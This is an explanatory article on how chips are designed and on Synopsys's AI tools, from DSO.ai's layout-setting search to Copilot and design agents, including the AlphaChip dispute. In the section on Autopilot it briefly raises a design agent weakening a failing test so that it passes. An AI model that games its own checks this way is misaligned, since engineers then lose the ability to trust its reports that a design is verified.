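# Synopsys.ai, DSO.ai and the use of AI to design chips

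## How a chip is designed and where Synopsys's software is used

Synopsys is an American company that sells software for designing computer chips, known as electronic design automation (EDA) software. These programs turn a description of a circuit into a layout that a factory can manufacture, and check the design along the way. Synopsys has been in this business since the late 1980s, when it released Design Compiler, a program that converts code describing a circuit into logic gates. Its main rivals are Cadence and Siemens, which *AI Reinvents Chip Design*, in Communications of the ACM, names alongside it. Synopsys also sells ready-made circuit blocks, and it now owns Ansys, whose software simulates physical effects such as heat.

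Since 2020 Synopsys has been adding AI to its design tools. The first products searched for good tool settings. Later ones include a chat assistant and agents, which are AI models that run tools, read the results and decide their next step towards a goal. Chipmakers also write their own AI tools. Nvidia uses reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and reward) to design small circuits, and its Hopper AI processor contains nearly 13,000 of these circuits, according to Communications of the ACM.

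A multiplier is a useful example for following a design from start to finish. Running an AI model is mostly multiplying and adding numbers, so an AI chip has thousands of multipliers, and a saving in the multiplier's design is repeated across the chip.

### Specification and RTL

The engineer starts with a specification: how many bits each number has, whether numbers can be negative, how many products the block must deliver per second, and how much power and area it may use. Software helps less here than at any later step, and a mistake can go unnoticed for a long time. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an AI agent a 219-word requirements document for a small processor and let it work through to a finished layout. One line capped the average number of clock cycles per instruction at 1.5. Without that line, the agent sometimes built a processor that handled branches,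 the points where a program jumps elsewhere, much worse. Checking such a processor against its specification would not expose the problem, because the specification did not require better performance.

Next the engineer writes register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in the language SystemVerilog. This code specifies what the circuit does in each clock cycle. Within a cycle, signals travel from one set of registers (small memory cells) through logic gates to the next set. The slowest of these paths, called the critical path, limits how fast the clock can run.

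For the multiplier, the main decision is how to add up the partial products. Long multiplication of two 16-bit numbers produces 16 of them. Booth encoding roughly halves that number, and a Wallace tree adds many partial products in parallel. The agent in *Design Conductor* combined the two and split the work over four clock cycles. This multiplier could run at 2.57 GHz on its own, but the processor around it reached only 1.48 GHz, so a simpler multiplier might have done just as well.

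*PRISM* (2026), a paper on improving RTL automatically, points out that smaller choices, such as sharing an arithmetic unit or rewriting a comparison, can also change the speed and power of the final circuit, even when the overall structure stays the same.

### Power, performance and area

Designers judge a circuit by its power, performance and area (PPA), which they trade against one another. Multipliers are a clear example. In *NL2GDS*, Eland, Thiyagalingam and colleagues (2026) used language models and open-source EDA tools to lay out two 16-bit multipliers. The first does the whole calculation in one go. The second is pipelined, meaning that registers divide the calculation into stages so that a new multiplication can start before earlier ones finish.

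| | Single step | Pipelined |
|---|---|---|
| Longest delay | 17.8 ns | 7.6 ns |
| Highest clock rate | 56 MHz | 132 MHz |
| Power | 1.2 mW | 2.4 mW |
| Area | 27,771 µm² | 58,071 µm² |

(The clock rates follow from the delays. Both are very low by the standards of AI chips, partly because the layouts use an old 130-nanometre manufacturing process.)

The pipelined circuit can do about 2.3 times as many multiplications per second as the slow one, but it uses twice the power and 2.1 times the area. Two copies of the slow circuit would double the output for double the power and area, so pipelining gives only about 12% more multiplications per second from the same area of silicon. That gain is worth having on a chip that consists mostly of multipliers, but the slower, smaller circuit is clearly better for a device that needs only an occasional multiplication.

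### Verification

Verification means checking that the RTL does what the specification requires. The engineer writes a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the circuit and compares the outputs with a trusted reference. A simulator then computes how every signal changes over time. Synopsys (2026) lists VCS as its simulator.

Testing a design is difficult because there are so many possible cases. A fast machine could just about test all of the roughly 4.3 billion pairs of 16-bit numbers. But there are about 1.8 × 10^19 pairs of 32-bit numbers, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. The engineer therefore has to decide which cases to test and when to stop, or use formal verification, in which software proves that a property holds for all inputs at once.

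Many bugs lie in the connections between a block and its surroundings. In *Design Conductor*, the processor has to wait for its multiplier, which takes several cycles. When the agent reviewed the design, it traced what happens if the next instruction needs the product or a branch arrives during a multiplication. Simulation then revealed a different bug. After a jump, the processor failed to discard an instruction it had already fetched, and the third value it stored went to the wrong register. Fixing a bug at this stage means editing the code and rerunning the tests.

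Engineers also load the RTL into reprogrammable chips (FPGAs), which run it far faster than a simulator. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) describes a course in which students use FPGA prototypes to test start-up, software and physical connections, because a block that passes simulation can still fail in a working system.

Verification takes a large part of the effort, though estimates of the share vary. In Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people working on chip and FPGA projects, it takes roughly half of project time. Krishna and colleagues give a common estimate of over 50% of spending. The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimated a much lower share for a large chip on a 2-nanometre process, about $154 million out of $725 million, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million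 to Design*. Part of the gap arises because the IBS total includes about $314 million for software.

### Physical design

Physical design turns the RTL into logic gates, places them on the chip and wires them together. Synopsys's main program for this is Fusion Compiler.

The first part is logic synthesis. According to *AutoEDA* (2025), the software translates the RTL into a network of simple logic operations, rearranges the network to shorten its longest chains, and then builds it from standard cells, the ready-made gates in the factory's catalogue. The output is a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. The engineer sets the target clock rate and chooses which cells the software may use. An equivalence check then proves that the netlist behaves identically to the RTL. Without this check, a fault introduced during synthesis could reach the finished chip even though the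 RTL passed every test.

*OpenLayout* (2026), which presents an open platform for physical design, divides the rest of the work into five steps. For a block of multipliers they look roughly like this:

| Step | What the engineer decides | What the software computes | How a mistake shows up later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floorplanning | Where the multipliers sit relative to the memories that feed them | Regions for the blocks and positions for their connections | Long wires that no later step can shorten |
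| Power planning | How much metal to spend on power supply | A grid of supply wires and the voltage lost along it | Gates that slow down when many multipliers switch at once |
| Placement | How tightly to pack the cells | A position for every cell that keeps wires short | Areas too crowded to wire |
| Clock tree synthesis | How much difference in the clock's arrival time to accept | A network of amplifiers that carries the clock to every register | Registers that store a value too early or too late |
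| Routing | Which connections get priority | A path for every wire through the layers of metal | Detours that add delay, or wires too close to manufacture |

### Why engineers repeat physical design

Every early step depends on details that are decided only in later steps. Synthesis has to choose gates before anyone knows how long the wires between them will be, and signals take longer to travel along longer wires.

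Suppose the clock allows one nanosecond per cycle. Synthesis estimates 0.7 nanoseconds for the gates on the multiplier's critical path and 0.2 for the wires, so the path fits. Then routing sends the wires around a crowded area, which increases their delay to 0.4 nanoseconds. The path now needs 1.1 nanoseconds, so the multiplier is too slow. The engineer can move the cells, which lengthens other wires, or use stronger gates, which draw more power and may overload the supply grid. Lowering the clock rate would slow the whole chip. The last resort is to change the RTL and start again from synthesis.

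This is a routine part of every project. *VeriLoC* (2025), a paper on predicting circuit quality from code, says that engineers often repeat placement and routing many times because they lack reasonable estimates, at each step, of the effects on later steps. The agent in *Design Conductor* had the same problem. It often began with connections between pipeline stages that made the critical path too long, and found the problem only in the timing results. It once wrongly concluded that fewer lines of dependent code would mean a shorter path on the chip, and corrected the mistake only after a timing report. To choose between two ways of handling branches, it took both through to a finished layout and compared them.

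Because the two multipliers are small, Eland and colleagues could run their layout tools 98 times in about an hour for $1.12. But the tools have around 800 adjustable parameters, so 98 runs test very few of the possible combinations. Each run takes far longer on a commercial chip. DSO.ai automates the search for good settings, which Synopsys (2020) said usually took many weeks of experiments, guided by engineers' experience and "tribal knowledge".

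Better early estimates would also cut the number of rounds. Synopsys (2026) has started to build Ansys's calculations of heat and voltage drop into its design tools, so that engineers can find problems with either before the final checks. Customers were testing the first of these additions in March 2026.

### Signoff and tape-out

Signoff is the set of final checks that a layout must pass before it goes to the factory. Synopsys's PrimeTime checks timing by adding up the delays along the paths between registers, under conditions such as high temperature and low voltage, and reports every path that is too slow. Another program, IC Validator, checks the shapes in the layout against the factory's rules. The engineer decides which violations to repair and how to repair them without causing new ones.

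Krishna and colleagues call a last-minute RTL change the most expensive and painful part of the process, because it undoes finished work and may introduce new bugs. A flaw in the multiplier that would have taken an afternoon to fix during simulation requires another round of synthesis, layout and signoff at this stage.

The company then sends the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes a set of masks, the stencils it uses to print the circuit layer by layer. A mask set for the old 45-nanometre process costs $3 million, according to a University of Cambridge course. Krishna and colleagues say a single tape-out for a current chip can cost tens of millions of dollars.

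The cost of a whole design is more contested. One estimate, from IBS, is $725 million, while SemiAnalysis' *the dark side of the semiconductor* reports that startups have made advanced 7-nanometre chips for $50–75 million, including software and tape-out. The two figures are for different processes and probably very different chips, so they don't directly contradict each other. By either estimate, a second tape-out is a serious expense, and the company also has to wait for the factory again.

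### Manufacture and the first silicon

Chips are tested after manufacture, but engineers have to prepare for this long before. They add circuits to the design that let a test machine set and read the registers inside the chip, and Synopsys's TestMAX software supports this work. The machine can then identify individual chips with manufacturing defects, such as a faulty multiplier. The engineers also mount the first chips on a board and run real software on them. If they find a design error that software can't work around, they have to change the design and pay for new masks, which is called a respin.

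Respins are normal. In Siemens EDA's 2026 survey of people on chip projects, only 5% reported success with the first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. The drop is large, although Siemens sells verification software and has an interest in such numbers, and many participants work on processors and AI accelerators, which are hard to get right. Logic errors remain a major cause of respins, but participants also named firmware, power, timing and security, so flawless RTL would not prevent every respin.

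Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips worked, but a design flaw lowered their yield, the share of good chips from each wafer. According to Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang*, the manufacturer TSMC discovered the flaw late, and Nvidia had to rework the design before mass production. After press reports of a possible delay of months, Nvidia raised the yield in 2024 by changing a mask, according to heise online's *Blackwell*.

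### Synopsys's AI products by date

Synopsys first applied AI to physical design and has since extended its AI products to nearly every step described above. The newest were not yet generally available in autumn 2026. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reported that general availability of Autopilot was due by the end of the year. *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys* (Design & Reuse) mentions only early work on GPT-Synopsys with leading chip companies.

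- March 2020: DSO.ai searches for the physical design settings that give the best PPA.
- March 2023: the Synopsys.ai suite joins DSO.ai with VSO.ai for verification and TSO.ai for chip testing, as Synopsys describes it.
- 2023: Synopsys.ai Copilot answers questions about the tools and, in later versions, writes scripts and RTL.
- 2025: AgentEngineer agents are to carry out design tasks; Synopsys (2025) showed a first prototype that year.
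- 28 September 2026: Autopilot coordinates AgentEngineer agents for verification, physical design and manufacturing.
- 30 September 2026: GPT-Synopsys, a joint project with OpenAI, is to be a model that operates Synopsys's tools itself.

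## Choosing layout settings with DSO.ai

DSO.ai automates much of the trial and error in physical design. The engineer supplies the RTL and the targets, and DSO.ai runs the layout software many times with different settings to find those that give the best PPA. This is usually called design-space optimization. Synopsys's existing programs, Fusion Compiler and IC Compiler II, still produce the layout, as Synopsys's *Deliver Better, Faster, Cheaper Semiconductors with DSO.ai* explains.

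DSO.ai therefore doesn't invent the chip's architecture. If the RTL describes a multiplier with four pipeline stages, every layout that DSO.ai tries will have four stages, even if two would have been better.

### The search loop

The engineer first names the quantities to improve and the settings that DSO.ai may change. *Reinforcement Learning-Driven Optimization for Superior Performance, Power and Productivity in Chip Design* (Andersen, 2022) lists tool options, the floorplan, the structure of the clock tree, the power grid, the choice of standard cells and the supply voltage. In one of its examples, the goal was to reduce leakage, the power that transistors lose even when they aren't switching, without worsening the timing.

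DSO.ai then starts many layout runs in parallel on a cluster of computers. According to Verma's *DSO.ai* (2024), each run sends back data as it goes, such as maps of crowded areas, the slowest paths and the positions of the cells. DSO.ai can let a run continue, stop it, change its settings or fork it. Forking copies a half-finished layout and completes the copies with different settings, so the early steps don't have to run again.

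DSO.ai decides between these options by reinforcement learning, which needs a state, a set of actions and a reward. In Verma's example they are:

- State: the design as it stands, such as the netlist that comes out of synthesis.
- Action: running the next step with particular settings, such as placement with a certain combination of options.
- Reward: a score for the result, such as how little congestion there is after placement.

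The action produces a new state (here, a placed netlist), and the process repeats until the layout is complete. Over many runs, the program learns which settings tend to lead to a good final layout from a given state. The final layout matters more than the score at any one step, because a placement with very short wires can still be bad if it leaves no room to route them.

DSO.ai uses what it learns from one search in later ones. Verma describes a "cold start" for a new design, when DSO.ai has to learn from scratch, and a "warm start" after the engineers revise that design. Close to tape-out, DSO.ai can rerun the best recipe so far. On a new project, it can favor settings that worked on similar designs. Reusing earlier results is useful because RTL changes throughout a project, and a full search after each change would take a lot of computing.

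### A worked example

Suppose the engineer lets DSO.ai adjust twelve settings, each with four possible values, for a block of multipliers. That makes 4^12 = 16,777,216 recipes. If a run takes ten hours, trying them all one after another would take about 19,000 years. DSO.ai might instead do six rounds of 50 runs in parallel, which would take two and a half days and cover 300 recipes, about 0.002% of the total.

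Trying 300 random recipes gives a 95% chance of including at least one from the best 1%, but only a 26% chance of including one from the best 0.1%. So learning helps most when the engineer wants one of the very best recipes. A fair test of DSO.ai would compare it with a random search that uses the same number of runs.

DSO.ai also needs a way to rank the layouts. A simple reward is a weighted average of the improvements in power, timing and area over the current layout. The table shows scores for three invented runs under two weightings. The first suits a battery-powered device (60% power, 20% timing, 20% area) and the second a fast server chip (20% power, 70% timing, 10% area).

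| | Power | Timing | Area | Battery score | Server score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 10% better | 2% worse | 2% better | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Run B | 2% better | 6% better | 1% worse | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Run C | 12% better | 7% better | 6% better | 9.8 | 7.9 |

The choice between A and B depends entirely on the weights, which the engineer has to set. Run C scores higher than both under either weighting, but suppose it does so by packing the cells so tightly that 40 wires are closer together than the factory's rules allow. The factory can't make this layout, but the reward has no term for the rules, so DSO.ai would pick C and try similar recipes in the next round.

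Early in a search, it may be better to subtract points for each design-rule violation than to reject every layout that has one, since a layout with three violations could be one setting away from a clean one. In Andersen's example, leakage and timing are the main metrics and design-rule violations are a secondary one. That is reasonable for a search, as long as the chosen layout still goes through the full signoff.

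### What customers have reported

Nearly all public results for DSO.ai come from Synopsys's announcements, some of which trade sites such as The Fast Mode and Semiconductor Digest have carried. They measure quite different things:

| Customer | Result | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, 2020 | Better PPA in as few as 3 days | Several experts working for over a month | Synopsys |
| Samsung, a later high-performance chip | Clock over 100 MHz faster, with lower power | The project's own target | The Fast Mode |
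| STMicroelectronics, 2023 | Over 3x productivity in exploring PPA for an Arm processor core | Not stated | Semiconductor Digest |
| SK hynix, 2023 | 15% less cell area and a 5% smaller die | Not stated | Semiconductor Digest |
| First 100 tape-outs, 2023 | Over 3x productivity, up to 25% less power | Not stated | Semiconductor Digest |

Renesas, which makes chips for cars, adopted DSO.ai in April 2021. It expected DSO.ai to find better PPA, according to the announcement by Synopsys (2021), which contains no measurements for Renesas.

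The SK hynix result is the easiest to interpret. A 5% smaller die means roughly 5% more chips from each wafer, which is worth a lot to a company that makes memory in huge volumes. The Samsung figure is harder to judge without knowing the target. An extra 100 MHz is a 10% gain on a 1 GHz chip but only about 3% on a 3 GHz chip, and the target may have been easy to beat.

The baseline matters just as much for the productivity figures. Samsung compared three days with more than a month of work by several experts. In their talks, Andersen compared "few days" with over 100 engineer-months, and Verma compared weeks of work by one engineer with months of work by several, calling this a tenfold gain. The customers in the table reported gains of about threefold. Each figure may be right for its own project, but an average would mean very little because the baselines differ.

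"Up to 25%" is the best case out of 100 tape-outs. Verma reports total power savings of 3% and 5% for two customers, and 9% across ten blocks handled by a single engineer. Diamantidis (2021), in *Enhancing Chip Design with Artificial Intelligence*, reports up to 15% for an unnamed North American manufacturer. Synopsys picked all of these examples, so a typical project may well save less. Still, saving a few percent through better settings alone is a good result, especially if experts had already tuned the design.

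None of these results includes the number of runs or the computing time used. The productivity figures measure engineers' time, so an engineer who can start hundreds of runs will look more productive even if the search method is poor. In *Solvers, Engines, Tools and Flows*, Kahng (2024) lists DSO.ai and its Cadence counterpart, Cerebrus, among the successes of AI in physical design, but he lists the cost of machines, software licenses and repeated learning runs among the disappointments. Kahng is a professor at UC San Diego and a prominent critic of another AI layout method, so his approval of DSO.ai carries some weight.

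Many published tuners for layout tools use Bayesian optimization rather than reinforcement learning. Such a tuner fits a statistical model to its completed runs. The model predicts a score for each untried recipe and how uncertain that score is, and the tuner next tries recipes whose predicted score is either good or very uncertain. The tuner usually learns only from the final score of each run. DSO.ai can also use results from partway through a run, which should help when runs are long and bad ones show early signs of trouble. But neither Andersen's talk nor Verma's compares the two methods on the same design with the same number of runs, so it's unclear how much reinforcement learning adds.

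Customers evidently find DSO.ai useful, whatever the exact gains. Commercial tape-outs reached 100 by February 2023 and passed 400 the same year, according to Verma. Futurum's *Synopsys Q4 FY 2025 Earnings Highlight Resilient Demand, Ansys Integration* gives a more recent figure of nearly 5,000 active users at the largest chipmakers, but this counts users of the whole Synopsys.ai suite, not DSO.ai tape-outs.

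### The same search in verification, test and analog design

The other optimization tools in the suite apply the same idea to different settings and goals.

VSO.ai is a verification tool that chooses which simulations to run, so that the tests exercise more of the design's behavior in less time. The usual measure is coverage, the share of the code or of a list of situations that the tests have reached. High coverage doesn't prove that the outputs were correct.

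TSO.ai looks for settings that produce fewer test patterns for finished chips while catching the same share of manufacturing defects. Every chip then spends less time on the test machine.

ASO.ai extends the search to analog circuits, such as amplifiers and clock generators, which handle continuously varying signals. It can adjust the sizes of individual transistors to trade speed against noise and power. Synopsys told investors in 2025 that AI was expanding into analog design, according to Alpha Spread. Synopsys also added 3DSO.ai for chips with several dies in one package, where heat and power delivery are harder to manage.

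### The dispute over Google's AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to place macros (large ready-made blocks such as memories) directly, while DSO.ai uses it to choose settings for a program that places them.

AlphaChip divides the chip's area into a grid and places one macro at a time. Once all the macros are placed, a conventional algorithm arranges groups of standard cells around them. AlphaChip then receives a reward based on estimates of wire length, density and congestion. It uses estimates because measuring real PPA would require a complete layout run, which is too slow to repeat for every practice layout. The method also needs a lot of practice, which *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) identifies as a weakness.

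In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Google researchers wrote that the method produced floorplans in under six hours that matched or beat those of human engineers in power, performance and area. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023; revised as *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*) tested the method on other designs and found that human experts and simulated annealing did better in most cases, as *Communications of the ACM* reported at the time. Simulated annealing is a technique from the 1980s that moves blocks at random and keeps every change that improves the layout. Early on, it also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, to avoid getting stuck.

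Igor Markov, a specialist in chip layout, published a broader critique in 2023. A version appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024 as *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. He argued that the *Nature* paper left out important steps and most of the data needed to reproduce its results. His evidence came from the study by Cheng and colleagues and an unpublished Google study.

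Markov's employment became part of the dispute. The biography in an early version of his critique, Markov (2023), describes him as a research scientist at Meta who had previously worked at Synopsys and Google. By November 2024 he was back at Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, the reply by three of AlphaChip's creators, complained that he had disclosed neither this job nor his part in writing the unpublished study. In 2026 the ACM, which published his article, attached an expression of concern to it and was investigating its content and disclosures. This is a good reason to be careful with Markov's more serious accusations, but it doesn't affect the measurements by Cheng and colleagues. (Kahng has a stake as well: he helped to develop an academic placement program that the *Nature* paper claimed to beat.)

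Goldie and colleagues objected that Cheng and colleagues had not pre-trained AlphaChip for the 2023 tests, so it had never practiced on other chips. In Google's own experiment on Ariane, a small open-source processor, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without pre-training to come close to the results it reached in six hours with pre-training. They also objected that the tests used 26 programs to collect practice data instead of 512, stopped training too early and relied on old manufacturing processes. Their reply lists AlphaChip layouts in real products, including 10 blocks of Google's TPU v5e AI chip, 15 of the TPU v5p and 25 of its successor, Trillium. *Nature* investigated the original paper and upheld it in 2024, with an addendum.

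Cheng and colleagues then repeated the work, and a journal accepted the new version in December 2025. They used Google's own pre-trained model, raised the number of data-collecting programs to 256, doubled the recommended training and added 7-nanometre designs. The results for BlackParrot, an open-source processor with four cores, on a 45-nanometre process were:

| | AlphaChip, pre-trained | Simulated annealing | Cadence's placer | Human expert |
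|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire length | 33.2 m | 28.9 m | 23.1 m | 25.9 m |
| Power | 4.57 W | 4.51 W | 4.43 W | 4.47 W |
| Total timing shortfall | 1,487 ns | 3,013 ns | 356 ns | 322 ns |
| Computing (CPU-hours) | 21,507 | 896 | 2.6 | none |

(The timing shortfall adds up the delays of signals that arrive too late. The computing figures count one GPU as ten CPUs.)

Cadence's placer produced shorter wires than AlphaChip on all nine combinations of design and process. AlphaChip had better timing than simulated annealing in most cases, and much better timing than Cadence's placer on Ariane at 45 nanometres. On the larger designs, however, human experts usually did better than AlphaChip.

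At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, the AlphaChip run for BlackParrot costs about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36. A company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a chip would happily pay the difference for a better layout, but AlphaChip's layout was not better overall.

One likely reason is the reward. Cheng and colleagues compared AlphaChip's estimates with the finished layouts for 30 placements of Ariane. The rank correlation was 0.40 with wire length and 0.32 with power, but only 0.05 to 0.09 with timing, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. So among fairly good placements, the reward was almost no help in predicting whether the chip would be fast enough. Goldie and colleagues respond that AI models often learn from imperfect signals, which is true, but a designer still needs the final layout to meet its timing. The 2026 paper on expert-level placement tries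 to solve this problem by learning the reward from human experts' layouts.

Pre-training mattered less than Google suggested in its reply. It saved little time on Ariane, but it helped on an enlarged version with 532 macros, where AlphaChip failed to learn from scratch. Simulated annealing still gave a better result there.

Google's strongest evidence for AlphaChip is a blind test from May 2020, in which its engineers compared layouts of 20 TPU blocks. They preferred AlphaChip's layouts to those of one commercial placer by 13 to 4, and to those of another by 15 to 1, with ties on the rest. AlphaChip may be better on TPU blocks, which it was trained on, and Google's chip designers trust it enough to have used it in several generations of TPU. But Google hasn't released the blocks, so outsiders can't check the comparison, and on public designs a commercial placer does better and uses far less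 computing power. The public results are the better guide for a company that doesn't design TPUs.

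## Writing and checking circuits with Copilot and AI agents

DSO.ai looks for better layouts of a circuit that engineers have already written. In November 2023, Synopsys brought AI to the earlier steps by releasing Synopsys.ai Copilot, a chat assistant, to early-access customers (Synopsys, 2023). Copilot uses OpenAI's language models, which Microsoft supplies through its Azure OpenAI Service.

At first, Copilot mainly answered questions about the tools and wrote scripts for them. An engineer might ask it for a script that lists the ten slowest paths through a multiplier, instead of searching the manuals or asking a colleague. According to Synopsys' *Advancing Chip Design with AI* (2025), customers found information and created scripts up to ten times faster. An engineer who spends an hour a day on such tasks would save up to 54 minutes, about 11% of an eight-hour day.

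Later versions also write RTL and formal assertions. An assertion is a precise statement about a circuit's behavior that formal verification software tries to prove. Microsoft's chip team uses Copilot to write assertions and their supporting code.

### An assertion that checks the wrong thing

Suppose several blocks share one memory. A block that needs the memory turns on a signal called `req`, and a small circuit called an arbiter answers by turning on `gnt`. The specification requires the arbiter to grant every request within three cycles. Here is that rule in SystemVerilog, followed by two faulty versions:

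```
// Within three: a grant follows each request after 1 to 3 cycles
req |-> ##[1:3] gnt

// Exactly three: a grant follows each request after 3 cycles
req |-> ##3 gnt

// Reversed: a request comes 1 to 3 cycles before each grant
gnt |-> $past(req,1) || $past(req,2) || $past(req,3)
```

All three compile. The table shows what happens when a block makes a single request, with both signals on for one cycle at a time.

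| Assertion | Grant after 2 cycles | Grant after 5 cycles | No grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within three | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Exactly three | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Reversed | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The "exactly three" version rejects a good arbiter, so the engineer will soon notice the mistake. The reversed version is much more dangerous because it accepts an arbiter that never grants anything. The formal software would report a valid proof, and the engineer might not notice the mistake.

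Even in the first version, if two requests arrive in consecutive cycles and one grant follows, that grant satisfies the assertion for both. If every request needs its own grant, the engineer has to add a counter for open requests. Copilot can write this supporting logic too, but someone has to notice that the English sentence was ambiguous.

Synopsys puts Copilot's accuracy on assertions at over 80% for syntax and 70% for function "for most properties", and credits these figures to unnamed industry experts. It doesn't explain what the 70% is a share of. Take 100 assertions, of which 80 compile:

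- If the 70% is a share of all 100, then 70 are correct and 10 compile but check the wrong thing.
- If it is a share of the 80 that compile, then 56 are correct and 24 check the wrong thing.

So between one in eight and three in ten of the assertions that compile would be wrong. "For most properties" may also mean the experts left out the hard ones. Whichever reading is right, an engineer still has to review every assertion. The figures date from May 2025, and today's models are probably better.

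*RTL-BenchLS* (2026), a benchmark for RTL tasks, has a much clearer main measure, the percentage of designs for which the model's version is formally proven equivalent to a reference. It also separately scores generated code on whether it has the correct port names, compiles and matches the reference in simulation.

### How well models write RTL

*How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026), an independent evaluation, found that the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90.8% of the problems. Sequential circuits were harder. They have registers, so their output depends on earlier cycles as well as the current inputs. Claude Opus 4.6 solved only 71.7% of these problems, and weaker models solved less than 50%.

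The leading models scored between 50.6% and 95.6% on finite-state machines, which are circuits that move between a fixed set of states. Most of these models solved 85–100% of the arithmetic problems. A multiplier without pipeline stages is therefore easier for them than an arbiter that has to remember which requests are waiting. Anthropic has since released stronger models than Opus 4.6, so the overall score is already out of date. The order of difficulty may last longer, since it was very similar across all the model families.

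These are small, self-contained problems with known answers. Real blocks are larger and their specifications are often incomplete, so the model has to run the design, find the errors and try again.

### Agents that run the tools

Synopsys grades the autonomy of its own AI from L1 to L5, much as carmakers grade self-driving. Roughly, L1 is an assistant such as Copilot, L2 is an agent for a single task, and L3 is several agents working together. At L4 the agents also adapt their plan to the results, and L5 is full autonomy.

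In March 2026 Synopsys showed what it called the first L4 workflow for design and verification. In it, AI agents write RTL from a specification and run a lint check, which looks for common coding mistakes. They then write testbenches for individual blocks, and test and correct the design until it meets its targets. Synopsys estimates that this work usually takes a team four to six months on a large chip. It reports that customers doubled their productivity, with gains of up to fivefold in select cases.

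This arrangement is risky because the agents write both the circuit and its tests from the same specification. If they misread "within three cycles" as "within four", the arbiter and the testbench will contain the same error and every test will pass. An engineer who writes a few key assertions by hand, without looking at the agents' work, has a better chance of catching it.

The verification agent that Synopsys (2026) presented in July, built with Nvidia's technology, covers verification from the first plan to the last test. For the arbiter, the process might look like this:

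1. **Goals:** The engineer supplies the specification, the RTL, any existing tests and a coverage target. A lead agent divides the work among specialized agents.
2. **Test plan:** The agents list the situations to test, such as two blocks requesting the memory in the same cycle or a request during a reset.
3. **Runs:** They write the tests and run them in a simulator.
4. **Debugging:** When a test fails, an agent traces the wrong signal back to its cause, which may be in the RTL or in the test itself.
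5. **Coverage:** The lead agent checks which situations the tests have missed and orders more tests until the design reaches the target.

Synopsys reports that this produces validated RTL up to 50 times faster, with 20% more coverage. But it describes the baseline only as traditional workflows without its agents, and doesn't give the size of the design or the time engineers spent reviewing the results. The coverage figure is also ambiguous, since a 20% gain from 75% could mean 90% or 95%.

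A day later, Synopsys (2026) announced a debugging workflow on Microsoft Discovery, Microsoft's platform for AI-assisted research. In early evaluations, it shortened the debugging cycle by 25–40%. Synopsys describes the workflow as "used by AMD" in the announcement's highlights, but writes further down that AMD is "actively evaluating" such workflows for its next products.

It's hard to see how the 40% and the 50-fold gain could both apply to the same ordinary project. Suppose debugging takes 40% of verification time and becomes 40% shorter. Even if everything else took no time, verification would be only about four times faster. The figures come from different workflows, so they don't contradict each other, but the 50-fold gain probably comes from a case with little difficult debugging.

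### Autopilot and what customers can buy

These agents run on Autopilot, a platform Synopsys announced in September 2026. It coordinates them, stores what they have learned about a project and controls their access to data. Downing counts seven specialized agents. In Synopsys' *Long-Horizon Domain-Specific Agents Across Silicon to Systems*, four of them handle verification, physical design, analog circuits and manufacturing. The other three deal with electromagnetic interference on circuit boards, the meshes used in physical simulation, and combustion in gas turbines. Customers can add their own agents and choose models from other companies.

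Engineers can set checkpoints in these workflows, according to Design & Reuse's *Inside Synopsys’ AgentEngineer*. A sensible place for one is before any change to a test, because an agent allowed to edit both the RTL and the tests could make a failing test pass by weakening it.

Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents* repeats the 50-fold figure and reports a 30% gain in productivity. The 30% figure is safer for planning a project, although it is also a best case.

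Synopsys already sells DSO.ai and Copilot, but the agents are still in trials. More than 50 customer engagements were underway in October, with general availability planned for the end of 2026, according to Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Expands Agentic AI Across Semiconductor Design With AgentEngineer and Autopilot*. Customers can also ask to evaluate the workflows on Microsoft Discovery.

Nvidia supplies models and software for the agents, sells the processors they run on, and bought $2 billion of Synopsys stock in December 2025. Its support for these products is therefore not independent evidence of their quality.

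### GPT-Synopsys

Most agents connect a general-purpose language model to the design tools. The model's training data may include manuals and scripts, but the model has had little training in using the tools. OpenAI and Synopsys want to change this with GPT-Synopsys, a joint project they announced on 30 September 2026. OpenAI licenses Synopsys's tools and uses them to develop a model that can operate the tools, interpret their output and improve a design over many attempts.

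The companies haven't described the training in detail, but design tools are well suited to reinforcement learning. The model can learn from a timing report or an equivalence check without an engineer grading every attempt. The reward must still include the right terms, as in DSO.ai.

Customers will buy the model, computing power and tool licenses as one service, and the two companies will share the revenue. OpenAI will host GPT-Synopsys. The companies promise to encrypt customers' data and not to train on it, but a chipmaker that never lets its RTL leave its own network could not use the service. Autopilot may suit such a chipmaker because it can run agents on the customer's own machines.

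### Circuits that OpenAI's models rewrote

OpenAI's models were already improving real chips before this agreement. OpenAI's *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (18 November 2026) describes the company's work on AMD's processors and on Jalapeño, its own chip for running AI models. In the work with AMD, the models rewrite the RTL, and Synopsys's tools then check that each block still behaves correctly and measure the effect on PPA.

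Rewriting the RTL allows changes that a search over layout settings can't make. *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), gives the example of a circuit that multiplies 16 pairs of numbers and adds up the products. Adding the products one after another puts 15 additions in a row. Adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs until one remains, uses the same number of additions but only four layers, so the longest path is much shorter. The designer can also choose which layer to put registers after, which affects both the clock rate and the number of bits to store.

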